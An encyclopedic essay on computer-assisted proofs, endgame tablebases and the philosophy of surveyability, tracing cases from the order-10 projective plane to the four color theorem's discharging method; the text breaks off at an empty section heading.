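# Computer-assisted proofs and endgame tablebases as knowledge no human can survey

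## Proof, calculation and checking cases

A computer-assisted proof is a mathematical proof in which a computer does part of the work, usually by going through more cases than any person could. An endgame tablebase lists the exact result, under perfect play by both sides, of every chess position with a given small set of pieces. In both, the machine takes so many steps that no reader can follow the reasons from start to finish, but people still accept the answer.

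Five cases come up often in discussions of the subject. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four color theorem, the claim that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring countries match. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, part text and part computer code, of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In May 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem with a 200-terabyte proof that, however the positive whole numbers are colored red or blue, some three of the same color satisfy a² + b² = c². Programmers have computed chess tablebases since the 1980s, and by 2018 these covered positions with up to seven pieces, including kings. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI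 company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. The proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of code that he produced with Claude, the company's AI model.

According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026), Alpöge thinks a printout of his proof would be far too long for any human to check. All five cases raise the question of whether people can know something when no person has followed the reasons for it.

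### Theorems, axioms and steps of inference

A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved, and before that it is a conjecture. A proof starts from definitions and from axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof, and proceeds by inference. Each step draws a new statement from earlier ones under a rule that never leads from true statements to a false one. For example, one may infer "this figure is a rectangle" from "every square is a rectangle" and "this figure is a square".

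Hales (2008), in *Formal Proof*, gives a very small example, the proof that 1 + 1 = 2. Write S(n) for the number that comes after n, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Then

1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2.

The first equality unpacks the definition of 1, the next two apply the rules for addition, and the last is the definition of 2. A pocket calculator also gives 2, and its user has good grounds for trusting it, but the four equalities also show why the answer is right. Hales uses this contrast to distinguish a computer calculation inside a proof from a formal proof of the same result, and he sees a large logical gulf between them.

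### Published proofs and formal proofs

Mathematicians publish proofs for other mathematicians to read. They leave out routine steps, assume a great deal of background, and often appeal to a picture where a trained reader could supply the argument. Sometimes the missing step is a real gap. In his first proposition, Euclid constructs an equilateral triangle by drawing two circles, each through the other's center, and assumes that the circles cross. Hales points out that Euclid's axioms do not guarantee this.

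A formal proof leaves nothing out. Harrison (2008) describes it as a proof in a precise artificial language that has a fixed repertoire of steps and is usually designed so that a purely mechanical process can check the proof. People write and check such proofs in programs called proof assistants. Lean, which Alpöge used, is among the best known.

Bourbaki, the collective pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians, thought that writing mathematics out in full formal detail was "absolutely unrealizable" because the result would be too long. Hales cites a calculation that the number 1 alone, fully expanded in Bourbaki's system, takes more than 4 trillion symbols. Proof assistants avoid this problem with foundations designed for practical use and libraries of finished theorems that anyone can build on, but formalizing a proof is still slow for people. In 2008 Hales put the standard benchmark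 at one week per textbook page. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* (2025) quotes Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, who gives several days or even several weeks for a one-page textbook proof whose concepts have already been formalized. Neither estimate covers code written by an AI model, which is how 17 million lines became possible.

The usual view, which *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) calls the Standard View, is that anyone willing to put in enough work can turn a correct published proof into a formal one. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) argues that this is vague. It could mean only that some formal proof of the same theorem exists, perhaps with a quite different argument, or it could mean that a formal proof exists which corresponds to the published one. A successful check of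 any formal proof of the theorem shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, but it vindicates the published argument only if the formal proof corresponds to that argument.

*An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) judges that formal mathematics is not yet a prominent part of mathematical practice. *What is a proof?* (2019) recommends that, wherever they can, mathematicians supply both a traditional proof for human readers and a formal one for machines. Usually the traditional proof comes first and somebody formalizes it later. Alpöge released the Lean code first, without a human-readable proof, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported, so there was no published argument for the formal proof to correspond to.

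### Proof by cases

Many theorems are about infinitely many objects, which nobody can check one at a time. A proof by cases instead sorts the objects into finitely many kinds and proves the theorem once for each kind.

We can prove that no square number ends in 2, 3, 7 or 8 by checking ten cases, even though there are infinitely many squares. Any whole number has the form 10k + d, where d is its last digit, and its square is 100k² + 20kd + d². The first two terms are multiples of ten, so the last digit of the square depends only on d. The squares of 0 to 9 end in 0, 1, 4, 9, 6, 5, 6, 9, 4 and 1, so the claim holds for every whole number.

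The algebra that reduces infinitely many numbers to ten digits takes thought, but checking the ten digits is routine enough for a machine. If the algebra had left ten million cases, the logic would be the same, but only a machine could check them all. Appel and Haken's proof similarly combines an argument that covers all maps with a finite list of configurations for a computer to check.

The reduction is necessary because checking the first billion squares would prove nothing about the next one. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, makes the same point with the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open. Extensive calculations suggested that it was true, but "absolutely nobody" accepted them as a proof.

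Some problems are finite from the start but still far too large to check case by case, so mathematicians must first reduce the number of cases. The search for a projective plane of order 10 is an example. A projective plane is a collection of points and lines in which every two lines meet in exactly one point and every two points lie on exactly one line. Its order is one less than the number of points on each line. Planes exist for every order that is a power of a prime number, and a theorem of 1949 rules out order 6, so 10 was the first doubtful case. A plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines, with eleven points on each line. It can be written as a square table of zeros and ones, with a row for each line, a column for each point, and a 1 wherever the point lies on the line. The table has 12,321 entries, far too many to try every way of filling them.

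Bright (2026), in *Can We Trust the Machine?*, retells how mathematicians cut the problem down. Add rows of the table together under the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. Each result is a word of 111 zeros and ones, and its weight is the number of ones in it. If w₁₂ stands for the number of words of weight 12, and so on, then any plane of order 10 must satisfy

w₁₉ = 141w₁₂ − 27w₁₅ + 7w₁₆ + 24,675.

If there are no words of weight 12, 15 or 16, there must be exactly 24,675 words of weight 19. Clement Lam, his colleagues and others set out to show that there are no words of any of these four weights, which would contradict that count. To rule out weight 12, for example, they assumed that such a word exists, which fixes part of the table, and had a program try every way of filling in the rest. That search took 183 days on a VAX 11/780 computer. Weight 19 took about two years on a VAX and three months on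 a Cray-1A supercomputer. By the end of 1988 all the searches had found nothing, and they concluded that no such plane exists.

### A priori and a posteriori knowledge

Philosophers call knowledge a priori when its justification does not rest on observation or experiment, and a posteriori, or empirical, when it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* gives an example of each. Anyone who understands the word "vixen" can tell that all vixens are female, but finding out whether all vixens are cunning requires observing foxes.

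A belief can be justified a priori even if a person needs experience to learn the concepts in it, such as vixen or number, because that experience plays no part in the justification. A priori justification can also fail. Someone who has worked carefully through a proof has less right to believe it after learning that they have a bad record with such proofs or that an expert has found a mistake.

Mathematics is the standard example of a priori truth, and natural science of a posteriori truth (Moser 2011, *A priori*). We know by thinking that 2 + 2 = 4, but we need an experiment to find out whether two quarts of one liquid and two of another make four quarts (with water and carbon tetrachloride they do not). The order-10 result fits this division awkwardly. It is a statement of pure mathematics, but people believe it partly because machines ran for years and reported nothing, and whether they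 worked properly is a fact about the physical world. Lam himself, in *Is This Really the End?*, called it "only an experimental result" and asked for independent verification or, better, a theoretical explanation.

### What can go wrong in a computed result

A computed result can be false because the mathematics that reduced the problem to a computation is mistaken, the program has a bug, or the hardware malfunctioned, and each calls for a different remedy.

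If the reduction contains a mistake, the computer checks the wrong list. This would happen in the example of the squares if the numbers that end in 7 were left out, or in the search for the plane if the weight equation were wrong. To catch such mistakes, other mathematicians read the argument, as they always have. Hales quotes the policy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, under which referees check the human part of a computer-assisted proof, the part that reduces the problem, in the traditional way. They may not go through the computer part line by line, and examine the safeguards against error instead.

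Bugs are common enough that this second standard should worry a reader. Hales puts the rate at about one bug per hundred lines in ordinary commercial software, and fewer than one per ten thousand in the most reliable software ever written, such as the code for the space shuttle. His own proof of the Kepler conjecture relied on about forty thousand lines of custom code, which would contain about four hundred bugs at the commercial rate and fewer than four at the shuttle rate. Most would not affect the answer, but nobody can tell which ones do without finding them.

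Lam wrote that programming mistakes are extremely easy to make, and his team compared two different programs on a sample of the cases. In 2011 Roy, a master's student, repeated the whole search using about four years of processor time on desktop computers. According to Bright, Roy also found no plane but did find discrepancies in the figures that Lam's team had reported. Bright and colleagues then did the search a third way in *A SAT-Based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (2021) and found inconsistencies in both earlier searches. Roy's search had supposedly shown that a certain 51-column fragment of a plane could not exist, but the new search produced one.

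All three searches found no plane. Their agreement is some evidence that none exists, but weaker evidence than agreement usually is, because a search that wrongly skips some cases will also tend to find nothing.

Hardware faults are rarer and more random. Lam reports that the Cray-1A accidentally changed a bit of its memory about once every thousand hours of computing, so he expected two or three such errors in his run, and his team found one by chance. Any of them could have deleted a branch of the search without anyone noticing, but he argued that this hardly mattered. The search had about half a million separate starting points, and a plane of order 10 would contain 24,675 words of weight 19, each of which leads to one of them. Even in the worst case, where all 24,675 lead to the same starting point, the chance that one of two or three random errors hit it is at most about six in a million.

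I find no hole in this as an argument about random faults, but it gives no protection against bugs.

 A bug that skips a certain kind of branch will skip it at every starting point.

Running the same program on another computer will therefore expose a hardware fault, but it will repeat any bug in the program. A program written from scratch by someone else has a good chance of exposing the bug, but if it starts from the same reduction, it will inherit any mistake there. Bright and colleagues instead translated the problem into a formula of true/false variables and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values makes such a formula true. The solver also writes a log of its deductions, a certificate that a much simpler program can verify. For the order-10 plane, the log fills 110 tebibytes and took 3.8 years to verify. Nobody has to trust the search code, because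 an error in the search would show up as a faulty step in the log. As Bright says, people still have to trust the translation of the problem into the formula, and he hopes somebody will eventually verify that step in a proof assistant such as Lean.

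## What it means to survey a proof

The program that verified the log for the order-10 plane ran for 3.8 years, and no person will ever read what it checked. Philosophers call such an argument unsurveyable. A surveyable proof is one that a human reader can check as a whole. The reader may use pencil and paper and take years, but must see that each step holds and that the steps together establish the theorem, without relying on a machine's report for any step.

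The word first had a narrower sense, in the work of the German mathematician David Hilbert in the 1920s and then in that of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

### Wittgenstein on copying a proof

Wittgenstein wrote that "a mathematical proof must be surveyable" in manuscripts of 1939 and 1940, which his editors later published in part as *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. The English translation renders his word *übersichtlich* as "perspicuous", but Fery (2014), in *Wittgenstein's Relation to Formalism*, prefers "surveyable" as more neutral. The remarks that follow are mostly about copying. A proof must be easy to reproduce exactly, and people must be able to decide with certainty whether they have the same proof twice or two different proofs. A change of handwriting or color doesn't make it a different proof.

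Felix Mühlhölzer, who wrote a commentary on these remarks, takes them literally. In *A mathematical proof must be surveyable* (2006), he reads Wittgenstein as claiming that people can reproduce a proof with certainty, as they reproduce a picture. On this reading, surveying a proof has little to do with understanding it.

The comparison with pictures distinguishes proofs from experiments. A chemist can repeat an experiment by recreating its conditions, even if the result is different. Repeating a proof means reproducing every step, including the last line, so a different last line makes it a different proof. Wittgenstein later explained his remark by writing that "causality plays no part in the proof".

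Mühlhölzer thinks Wittgenstein's target was the attempt to found mathematics on logic, above all *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913) by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead. Stating in pure logic, without numerals, that a library has at least 500 books takes 500 different letters, one for each book, and a clause for every pair of letters to state that those two books are different. That makes 500 × 499 ÷ 2 = 124,750 clauses. A proof in this notation that 200 books and 300 other books make 500 would be longer still. Anyone who copies it must write exactly 500 letters, and the only practical way to check is to count them. So the copyist needs ordinary arithmetic to be sure of having the right proof, although Russell offered such proofs as a basis for arithmetic. *Principia* saves much space with abbreviations, but Wittgenstein objected that these bring back the ordinary notation for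 numbers, which makes the foundation circular.

Floyd (2023) points out in *“Surveyability” in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing* that nobody can tell a row of ten strokes from a row of eleven at a glance, and that people can take in only about four objects without counting. But the numerals 10 and 11 are easy to tell apart, so what a person can survey depends on the notation as well as on the person.

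Mark Steiner took Wittgenstein's remark to mean that we could take in every proof at a glance. Mühlhölzer finds this implausible because long and complicated proofs are routine in mathematics, as Wittgenstein knew. Stefan Majetschak links the remark to Wittgenstein's wish for an overview of language that lets people see connections, which brings surveying much closer to understanding. Büttner, in *Surveyability and Mathematical Certainty* (2017), takes it to mean that people can call a pattern a "proof" only if they can agree, by mere observation, whether it has the right structure. He adds that mathematicians do not use the word that way, which seems right, since they call many arguments proofs that nobody could settle by looking.

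A large computer file at first seems to pass the copying test, because a computer can copy 200 terabytes and compare the copy with the original bit by bit. But a person who is told that the files match is relying on the computer to have worked properly, and Wittgenstein wanted to keep that kind of cause and effect out of a proof.

### Tymoczko's three criteria

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko brought surveyability into the debate about computers in 1979, in a paper on the four color theorem. Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. Mathematicians traditionally understand proofs to be convincing, surveyable, and formalizable (possible to write out as formal proofs). Tymoczko held that Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalizable but not surveyable, because no person could verify its calculations in a lifetime. He inferred that people know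 the theorem only with the help of experience, a conclusion that philosophers still dispute.

Womack (1993) argues in *The Crucial Role of Proof* that the second and third criteria, surveyability and formalizability, often conflict, and objects that Tymoczko's published work does not acknowledge this. Formalizing a proof fills in its missing steps, which makes each step easier to check but gives the reader far more of them. Bourbaki's formal definition of the number 1, for example, takes trillions of symbols when written out. A theorem can therefore have a surveyable published proof and an unsurveyable formal one, so surveyability is a property of a particular written proof, not of the theorem.

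Secco and Pereira also complain that Tymoczko stretches "survey" to mean sometimes taking in a proof at a glance, sometimes verifying it step by step, and sometimes being able to do the calculations by hand. Tymoczko remarked that no computer had printed out the complete proof of the lemma on which the theorem depends, but conceded that such a printout would not be much use to mathematicians. So even a complete and correct list of steps might not give a reader what he thought was missing.

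### Checking the steps and grasping the whole

Bassler (2006) distinguishes local from global surveyability in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*. As Secco and Pereira explain it, a proof is locally surveyable if somebody can verify it step by step, and globally surveyable if somebody can grasp that the steps are enough to prove the theorem.

A proof can be globally surveyable without being locally surveyable, and the reverse. The order-10 proof is globally surveyable, since a reader can see in an afternoon why the plane cannot exist if there are no words of weight 12, 15, 16 or 19. It is not locally surveyable, because nobody can go through the searches that ruled those words out. Many students have had the opposite experience with a textbook proof, accepting each line but reaching the end with no idea how the argument worked. Alpöge released his code without a written proof, so although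 a patient reader who knew Lean could check any given line, there was at first no outline from which anyone could grasp the whole.

Readers rarely work at either extreme. Lamberov (2024), in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, adds a "mesoscopic" kind, in which a reader grasps elementary steps as a group with the help of geometric intuition. Expert readers routinely do something like this. Few of them would check the expansion of (10k + d)² term by term when they can see that every term except d² is a multiple of ten.

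The philosopher Paul Teller objected in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician produces a proof that a reader cannot follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and Teller saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently as long as it uses the methods that people use. Womack similarly argues that whether something is a proof is a separate question from whether we can recognize it as one, or how confident we can be.

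Teller seems right about the word "proof", since a valid argument does not become invalid when its last competent reader dies. But a proof that nobody can recognize as a proof gives nobody any knowledge, so his reply does not answer Tymoczko's worry about knowledge. It does suggest treating surveyability as a relation between a proof and its readers, which can change when the readers change.

### Shortness, correctness and explanation

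"Surveyable" does not mean "short", though people often treat the two as synonyms. The Lucas–Lehmer test, which decides whether a number of the form 2ᵖ − 1 is prime, shows why. For an odd prime p, the test starts with 4, then repeatedly squares the number, subtracts 2, and keeps only the remainder after division by 2ᵖ − 1. The number 2ᵖ − 1 is prime exactly when the remainder after p − 2 rounds is 0.

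For p = 5, the number to test is 31, and there are three rounds. The first gives 4² − 2 = 14. The second gives 14² − 2 = 194, which leaves 8 after division by 31. The third gives 8² − 2 = 62, which leaves 0, so 31 is prime. In October 2024 a volunteer project announced that 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1 is also prime. A proof by the same test takes one sentence to state, but it has more than 136 million rounds, most of them on numbers with about 41 million digits. One could count the calculation as part of the proof, which would make the proof long. Either way, the length of the written proof is a poor guide to whether a reader can survey it, because they have to survey everything it relies on, including the calculation. Length does not rule out surveying either. Euclid's *Elements* has 465 propositions in thirteen books, and generations of students worked through large parts of it.

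A surveyable argument can still be wrong. In 1910 Max Dehn published a proof of a lemma about surfaces in three-dimensional space. A single reader could survey the proof, but Hellmuth Kneser found the gap in it only in 1929, and a correct proof came only in 1957. Conversely, an argument too long for anyone to read may contain no mistakes. Surveyability makes it possible for readers to find errors, but does not ensure that they will.

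Surveying a proof does not guarantee an explanation either. Anyone can square the digits 0 to 9 and conclude that no perfect square ends in 7, but this check gives no deeper reason why 7 is missing and 6 is not.

We should also separate the survey of a proof from the survey of how somebody found it. Euler conjectured that a fifth power is never the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that

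27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

No person went through the search, but anyone can check that both sides of the equation equal 61,917,364,224. For this reason De Mol (2012), in *Looking for Busy Beavers*, does not count a counterexample found by machine as a computer-assisted proof. She reserves the term for proofs that, in practice, people could not have found or verified by reasoning alone.

### One reader or many

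The definition refers to a human reader, and even some proofs worked out mostly by hand fail it. The best-known example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and undone. A simple group is one that does not break down into smaller groups, so finite simple groups play a role in the theory rather like that of prime numbers in arithmetic. According to the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several known infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred mathematicians, and few people, if any, have read all of it.

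Mathematicians used computer calculations to construct several of the 26 exceptions or to show that they are unique, but the written argument alone is too long for one reader. If one reader must survey the whole proof, the classification would be unsurveyable even without the computers. If a community can share the job, the written argument is surveyable, because somebody followed each part. Alan Turing's account of calculation offers some support for sharing. In his 1936 paper, which Floyd discusses at length, the "computer" is a person with pencil and paper who can always break off and forget about the work, as long as they leave a note of instructions on how to go on. Turing had the same person return to the work, but his procedure would also allow somebody else to continue from the note.

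Delegating the checking takes care of the individual steps, but someone still has to know that they fit together and that none is missing. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work on the classification of finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. But it depended on an unpublished manuscript about one class of groups, the quasithin groups, and that manuscript turned out to be unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages. For two decades, nobody had fully surveyed the parts of the proof, although many people outside the specialty believed someone had.

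Most mathematicians accept both the classification of finite simple groups and the four color theorem on the word of others. But people thought through nearly all of the classification's argument and could have objected to it, whereas Appel and Haken's calculations include many steps that no person ever thought through.

### How long a reader would need

If Alpöge's proof is 17.4 million lines long, a person who spent 10 seconds on each line would need about 48,000 hours to read it. At 8 hours a day and 250 days a year, that is about 24 years, an awful task but possible within one career.

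The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples is too long for anyone to read. If a page holds 3,000 characters and each character takes one byte, the file would fill about 67 billion pages. At two minutes a page, reading it would take about 250,000 years without a break, or more than a million working years.

Both results depend heavily on the assumed speed, and 10 seconds is enough to read a line of code but not usually to check it. At a minute a line, the Lean proof takes 145 working years. The 10,000 pages of the classification of finite simple groups would take 42 working days at two minutes a page, but nobody checks research mathematics at that rate. At a page a day they would take 40 years, longer than the Lean code at 10 seconds a line. No plausible speed would let one person get through the 200 terabytes.

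Time is one obstacle to surveying such a proof, and human error is another. Even a remarkably careful reader who misjudged only one line in 100,000 would misjudge about 174 of the 17.4 million lines. Wittgenstein asked whether a multiplication becomes more certain when twenty people go over it. For a short one the answer is surely no, but Floyd notes that repeated checking seems to play a different role in a very large formal proof. A second reader would probably catch many of the 174 mistakes, and a third would catch some more. A single complete reading would therefore satisfy the definition of surveyability but give the reader only weak grounds for confidence.

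### Whether there is a boundary

The Lucas–Lehmer test also makes it hard to draw a line between proofs that people can survey and proofs they can't. Anyone can survey the proof for p = 5. In 1876 Édouard Lucas used an early form of the test to show by hand that 2¹²⁷ − 1, a number of 39 digits, is prime. For p = 136,279,841 the work is far beyond anyone. The proofs stop being surveyable somewhere in between, but not at any particular round, since a person who can manage a given number of rounds can presumably manage one more. Philosophers call this the sorites, or heap, paradox: a single grain is not a heap, but taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.

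Secco and Pereira quote E. R. Swart's 1980 observation that proofs by cases vary widely in how hard they are to check. Some have cases so few and simple that we can test them in our heads, while others have so many that checking them is impossible without a computer.

In practice, there is sometimes a wide gap between the proofs people can survey and the ones they can't. De Mol studies the "busy beaver" problem, which concerns Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that write symbols on a tape. For a given number of internal states, the task is to find the machine that prints the most ones on a blank tape before stopping. With two states there are 6,561 machines, and participants in a seminar settled that case. With three states there are 4,826,809. Tibor Radó and Shen Lin used theoretical arguments to shorten the list, but they still needed a computer to check the rest. The number of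 states must be a whole number, so there is no case in between.

If surveyability is a matter of degree, it cannot easily support a difference in kind. Tymoczko claimed that the four color theorem was the first mathematical proposition that people know a posteriori. That requires a line between the theorem and every earlier result, but on a scale of difficulty the theorem is just further along than the long hand calculations of the nineteenth century. He could reply that differences of degree still matter, as the difference between day and night does although no minute separates them. That reply is fair when applied to checking, since 31 and the 41-million-digit number are not equally open to inspection, but it is a much weaker defense of the word "first".

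He could also draw a sharper line by asking whether every step has gone through some person's mind. But a ten-page proof that used a pocket calculator for one multiplication would then fall on the same side as the 200-terabyte file. To avoid that result, he would have to allow steps that a person could have done by hand, which again raises the question of how much a person could do.

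## How the four color theorem was proved

The four color theorem, Tymoczko's example, applies to flat maps on which every country is in one piece. Two countries count as neighbors only if they share a stretch of border. If meeting at a point were enough, a map cut like a pie would need as many colors as it has slices.

Francis Guthrie, who had just finished his studies at University College London, conjectured the theorem in 1852 after noticing that four colors were enough for a map of the counties of England. His brother Frederick asked his teacher, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, whether it was true, but De Morgan could not answer.

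Three colors are not enough for every map, because four countries can all border one another. De Morgan proved that five countries cannot all do so, but this does not prove the theorem, because a map might need five colors without containing five countries that all border one another. Similarly, a ring of five countries around a lake needs three colors although no three of them all border one another. Appel and Haken write in their account of their work that many amateurs have rediscovered De Morgan's result and believed that they had proved the theorem.

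### Maps as graphs

The coloring depends only on which countries are neighbors. A map can therefore be turned into a graph by placing a point (vertex) inside each country and joining the points of neighboring countries with a line (edge) across their shared border. The graph is planar, meaning that its edges do not cross. The task is now to color the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same color. The degree of a vertex is the number of its neighbors.

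The edges divide the plane into regions, or faces, including the unbounded one outside. Any face with more than three sides can be divided into triangles by adding edges across it. Extra edges can only make coloring harder, so it is enough to prove the theorem for triangulations, the graphs in which every face is a triangle.

Euler's formula for a connected planar graph with V vertices, E edges and F faces is V − E + F = 2. In a triangulation every face has three edges and every edge borders two faces, so 3F = 2E. Multiplying Euler's formula by 6 and replacing 6F with 4E gives

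6V − 2E = 12.

The degrees of all the vertices add up to 2E, because every edge has two ends. So if we write 6 − d next to every vertex, where d is its degree, these numbers add up to 12. If every vertex had six or more neighbors, none of the numbers would be positive, and their sum could not be 12. Every triangulation therefore has a vertex with at most five neighbors.

### Kempe's chains

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, used this fact in an argument that mathematicians accepted as a proof for eleven years. He supposed that the theorem was false and considered a smallest counterexample, a triangulation that needs five colors and has as few vertices as possible. Four colors are enough for any graph with fewer vertices. Kempe picked a vertex with at most five neighbors, removed it, colored the rest with four colors, and tried to put the vertex back. If this always worked, the counterexample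 would need only four colors, so it could not exist.

A vertex with three neighbors or fewer is easy to put back, since its neighbors leave a color free. A vertex with four neighbors causes trouble only if they all have different colors, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around the vertex. The red neighbor and every vertex that can be reached from it through only red and blue vertices form a Kempe chain. Exchanging red and blue throughout the chain leaves the coloring valid, because any red or blue vertex next to the chain would already belong to it.

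If the chain of red and blue vertices that starts at the red neighbor does not contain the blue neighbor, exchanging the colors in the chain turns the red neighbor blue, and the removed vertex can be red. If the chain does contain the blue neighbor, a path of red and blue vertices joins the two neighbors and forms a loop with the removed vertex. The loop separates the green neighbor from the yellow one. No path of green and yellow vertices can cross it, so the chain of green and yellow vertices that starts at the green neighbor never reaches the yellow neighbor. Exchanging the colors in that chain turns the green neighbor yellow, and the removed vertex can be green.

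When the removed vertex had five neighbors, Kempe sometimes needed two exchanges at once. Suppose the neighbors are, in order, blue, red, blue, green and yellow. If the red neighbor's red–green chain does not reach the green neighbor, or its red–yellow chain does not reach the yellow one, a single exchange frees red as before. If both chains connect, the red–green chain separates the blue neighbor beside the green one from the yellow neighbor, so Kempe could turn that blue neighbor yellow without changing the yellow one. The red–yellow chain separates the other blue neighbor from the green neighbor, so he could turn that one green without changing the green one. After both changes no neighbor is blue, so he colored the removed vertex blue.

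Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. Either exchange is valid alone, but both walls contain red vertices, so they can cross. The two chains Kempe wanted to change may then touch, so that a yellow vertex in one and a neighboring green vertex in the other both turn blue. Gonthier (2008) notes in *Formal Proof—The Four-Color Theorem* that inverting one chain can scramble others. Heawood could not repair the argument, but he used part of it to prove that five colors always suffice.

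### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

Kempe's plan was sound, though he failed to carry it out. He listed four local patterns, a vertex with two, three, four or five neighbors, at least one of which must appear in every triangulation. Mathematicians call such a list an unavoidable set. He then tried to prove that each pattern is reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. An unavoidable set whose patterns are all reducible proves the theorem, because a smallest counterexample would have to contain a pattern that cannot occur in it. Kempe's set fails only because nobody could show that a vertex with five neighbors is reducible, and the remedy is to replace that vertex with larger patterns.

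The larger patterns, called configurations, are connected patches of a triangulation, together with the degree of each of their vertices in the whole graph. The vertices surrounding a configuration form its ring. To prove a configuration reducible, a mathematician removes the patch and colors the rest of the graph with four colors, which must be possible because the rest is smaller than the counterexample. If the patch can then be colored to match the ring, nothing more is needed. If not, the mathematician tries to change the ring's colors with Kempe exchanges outside the patch. The rest of the graph is unknown, but the chains can connect the ring vertices in only finitely many ways, and red-blue chains cannot cross green-yellow ones. So a person or a program can check every coloring of the ring against every possible arrangement of chains.

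In 1913 George Birkhoff of Harvard showed that a smallest counterexample to the theorem cannot contain four vertices of degree 5 that form two triangles with a common edge, a configuration now known as the Birkhoff diamond. Its ring has six vertices. Wilson, in his history of the problem, explains that there are 31 essentially different ways to color the ring. Sixteen of them extend to the diamond directly, and Kempe exchanges turn each of the other fifteen into one that does.

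Some configurations fail this test but can be shown reducible by a stronger one, which replaces the patch with a smaller patch instead of deleting it. The new graph is still smaller than the counterexample, so four colors suffice for it, and only the ring colorings that the smaller patch permits need checking.

Each additional ring vertex roughly triples the number of colorings, from 31 for six vertices to 2,461 for ten and 199,291 for fourteen. Appel and Haken found that computer time about quadrupled with each added vertex.

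### Discharging

Proving that a set is unavoidable requires an argument that covers every triangulation. Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician who worked on the problem from the 1930s, invented the method that made this possible, which Haken later named discharging.

The proof assigns every vertex of degree d a charge of 6 − d. By the calculation from Euler's formula, the total charge is 12 in every triangulation. A vertex of degree 5 has charge 1, a vertex of degree 6 has none, and vertices of higher degree have negative charge. The proof then moves charge between neighboring vertices according to a fixed rule that keeps the total at 12, so some vertex must end up with positive charge. The rule limits the possible surroundings of such a vertex, and the list of those surroundings is an unavoidable set.

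For example, in 1904 Paul Wernicke proved that every triangulation whose vertices all have at least five neighbors contains either two neighboring vertices of degree 5 or a vertex of degree 5 next to one of degree 6. These triangulations are enough to consider because Kempe had dealt with the smaller degrees. To prove Wernicke's result by discharging, suppose that some such triangulation contains neither pair. Every neighbor of a degree-5 vertex then has degree 7 or more. Each degree-5 vertex gives one fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbors.

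The degree-5 vertices end with charge 0, and the degree-6 vertices stay at 0. A vertex of degree 7 starts at −1, so it would need six neighbors of degree 5 to become positive. Its seven neighbors form a ring, and any six of them include two adjacent ones, contrary to the assumption. A vertex of degree 8 starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, and vertices of higher degree fall further short. No vertex has positive charge, but the charges still add up to 12, a contradiction.

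Neither of Wernicke's two pairs is known to be reducible, so his set does not prove the theorem. The rule has to be changed until every vertex that ends up positive has a reducible configuration nearby. Appel and Haken set out to do this, and it takes many changes.

### The 1976 proof

Haken had heard Heesch lecture at the University of Kiel in 1948, where Heesch estimated that the proof might need about ten thousand configurations. In the 1960s Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher with a mathematics degree, wrote a program for Heesch that tested configurations for reducibility. Testing a typical configuration with a ring of twelve vertices took six hours, some with rings of thirteen took up to 61 hours, and those with rings of fourteen could not be tested. Wilson reports that the two men estimated the whole job would take up to 50,000 hours.

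Appel and Haken began working together at the University of Illinois in 1972. They thought it wasteful to test for reducibility at the start. Heesch had noticed certain features in configurations that always seemed to fail the test, so they looked for an unavoidable set of configurations with small rings and without those features, assuming that most would turn out to be reducible. They repeatedly ran a program that carried out the discharging, checked its output by hand, and revised the program. It then took them more than a year to prove that their procedure would always yield a finite set.

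By 1975 the program was combining the tricks Appel and Haken had programmed into it in ways they could no longer predict, and they compared it to a chess-playing machine. But the next improvements required rewriting it, so they dropped it and did the final discharging by hand, which let them change a rule in one place without disturbing the others. From January to June 1976 they went through the cases in which a vertex kept positive charge. Wherever their programs, written with the graduate student John Koch, found no reducible configuration nearby, they changed the rules to send the charge somewhere else.

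They made about 500 such changes. They analyzed some 10,000 neighborhoods by hand and more than 2,000 configurations by machine, using 1,200 hours on three computers. The final proof uses 1,482 reducible configurations, none with a ring of more than fourteen vertices. Some sources give the number as 1,936, which was the length of an earlier version of the list, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026).

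A large part of the proof was done by hand and a large part by machine. Paulson notes that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of the hand analysis, and that people worried about errors in the code but not about errors in the hand analysis. The known mistakes were in the hand work.

### Errors and repairs

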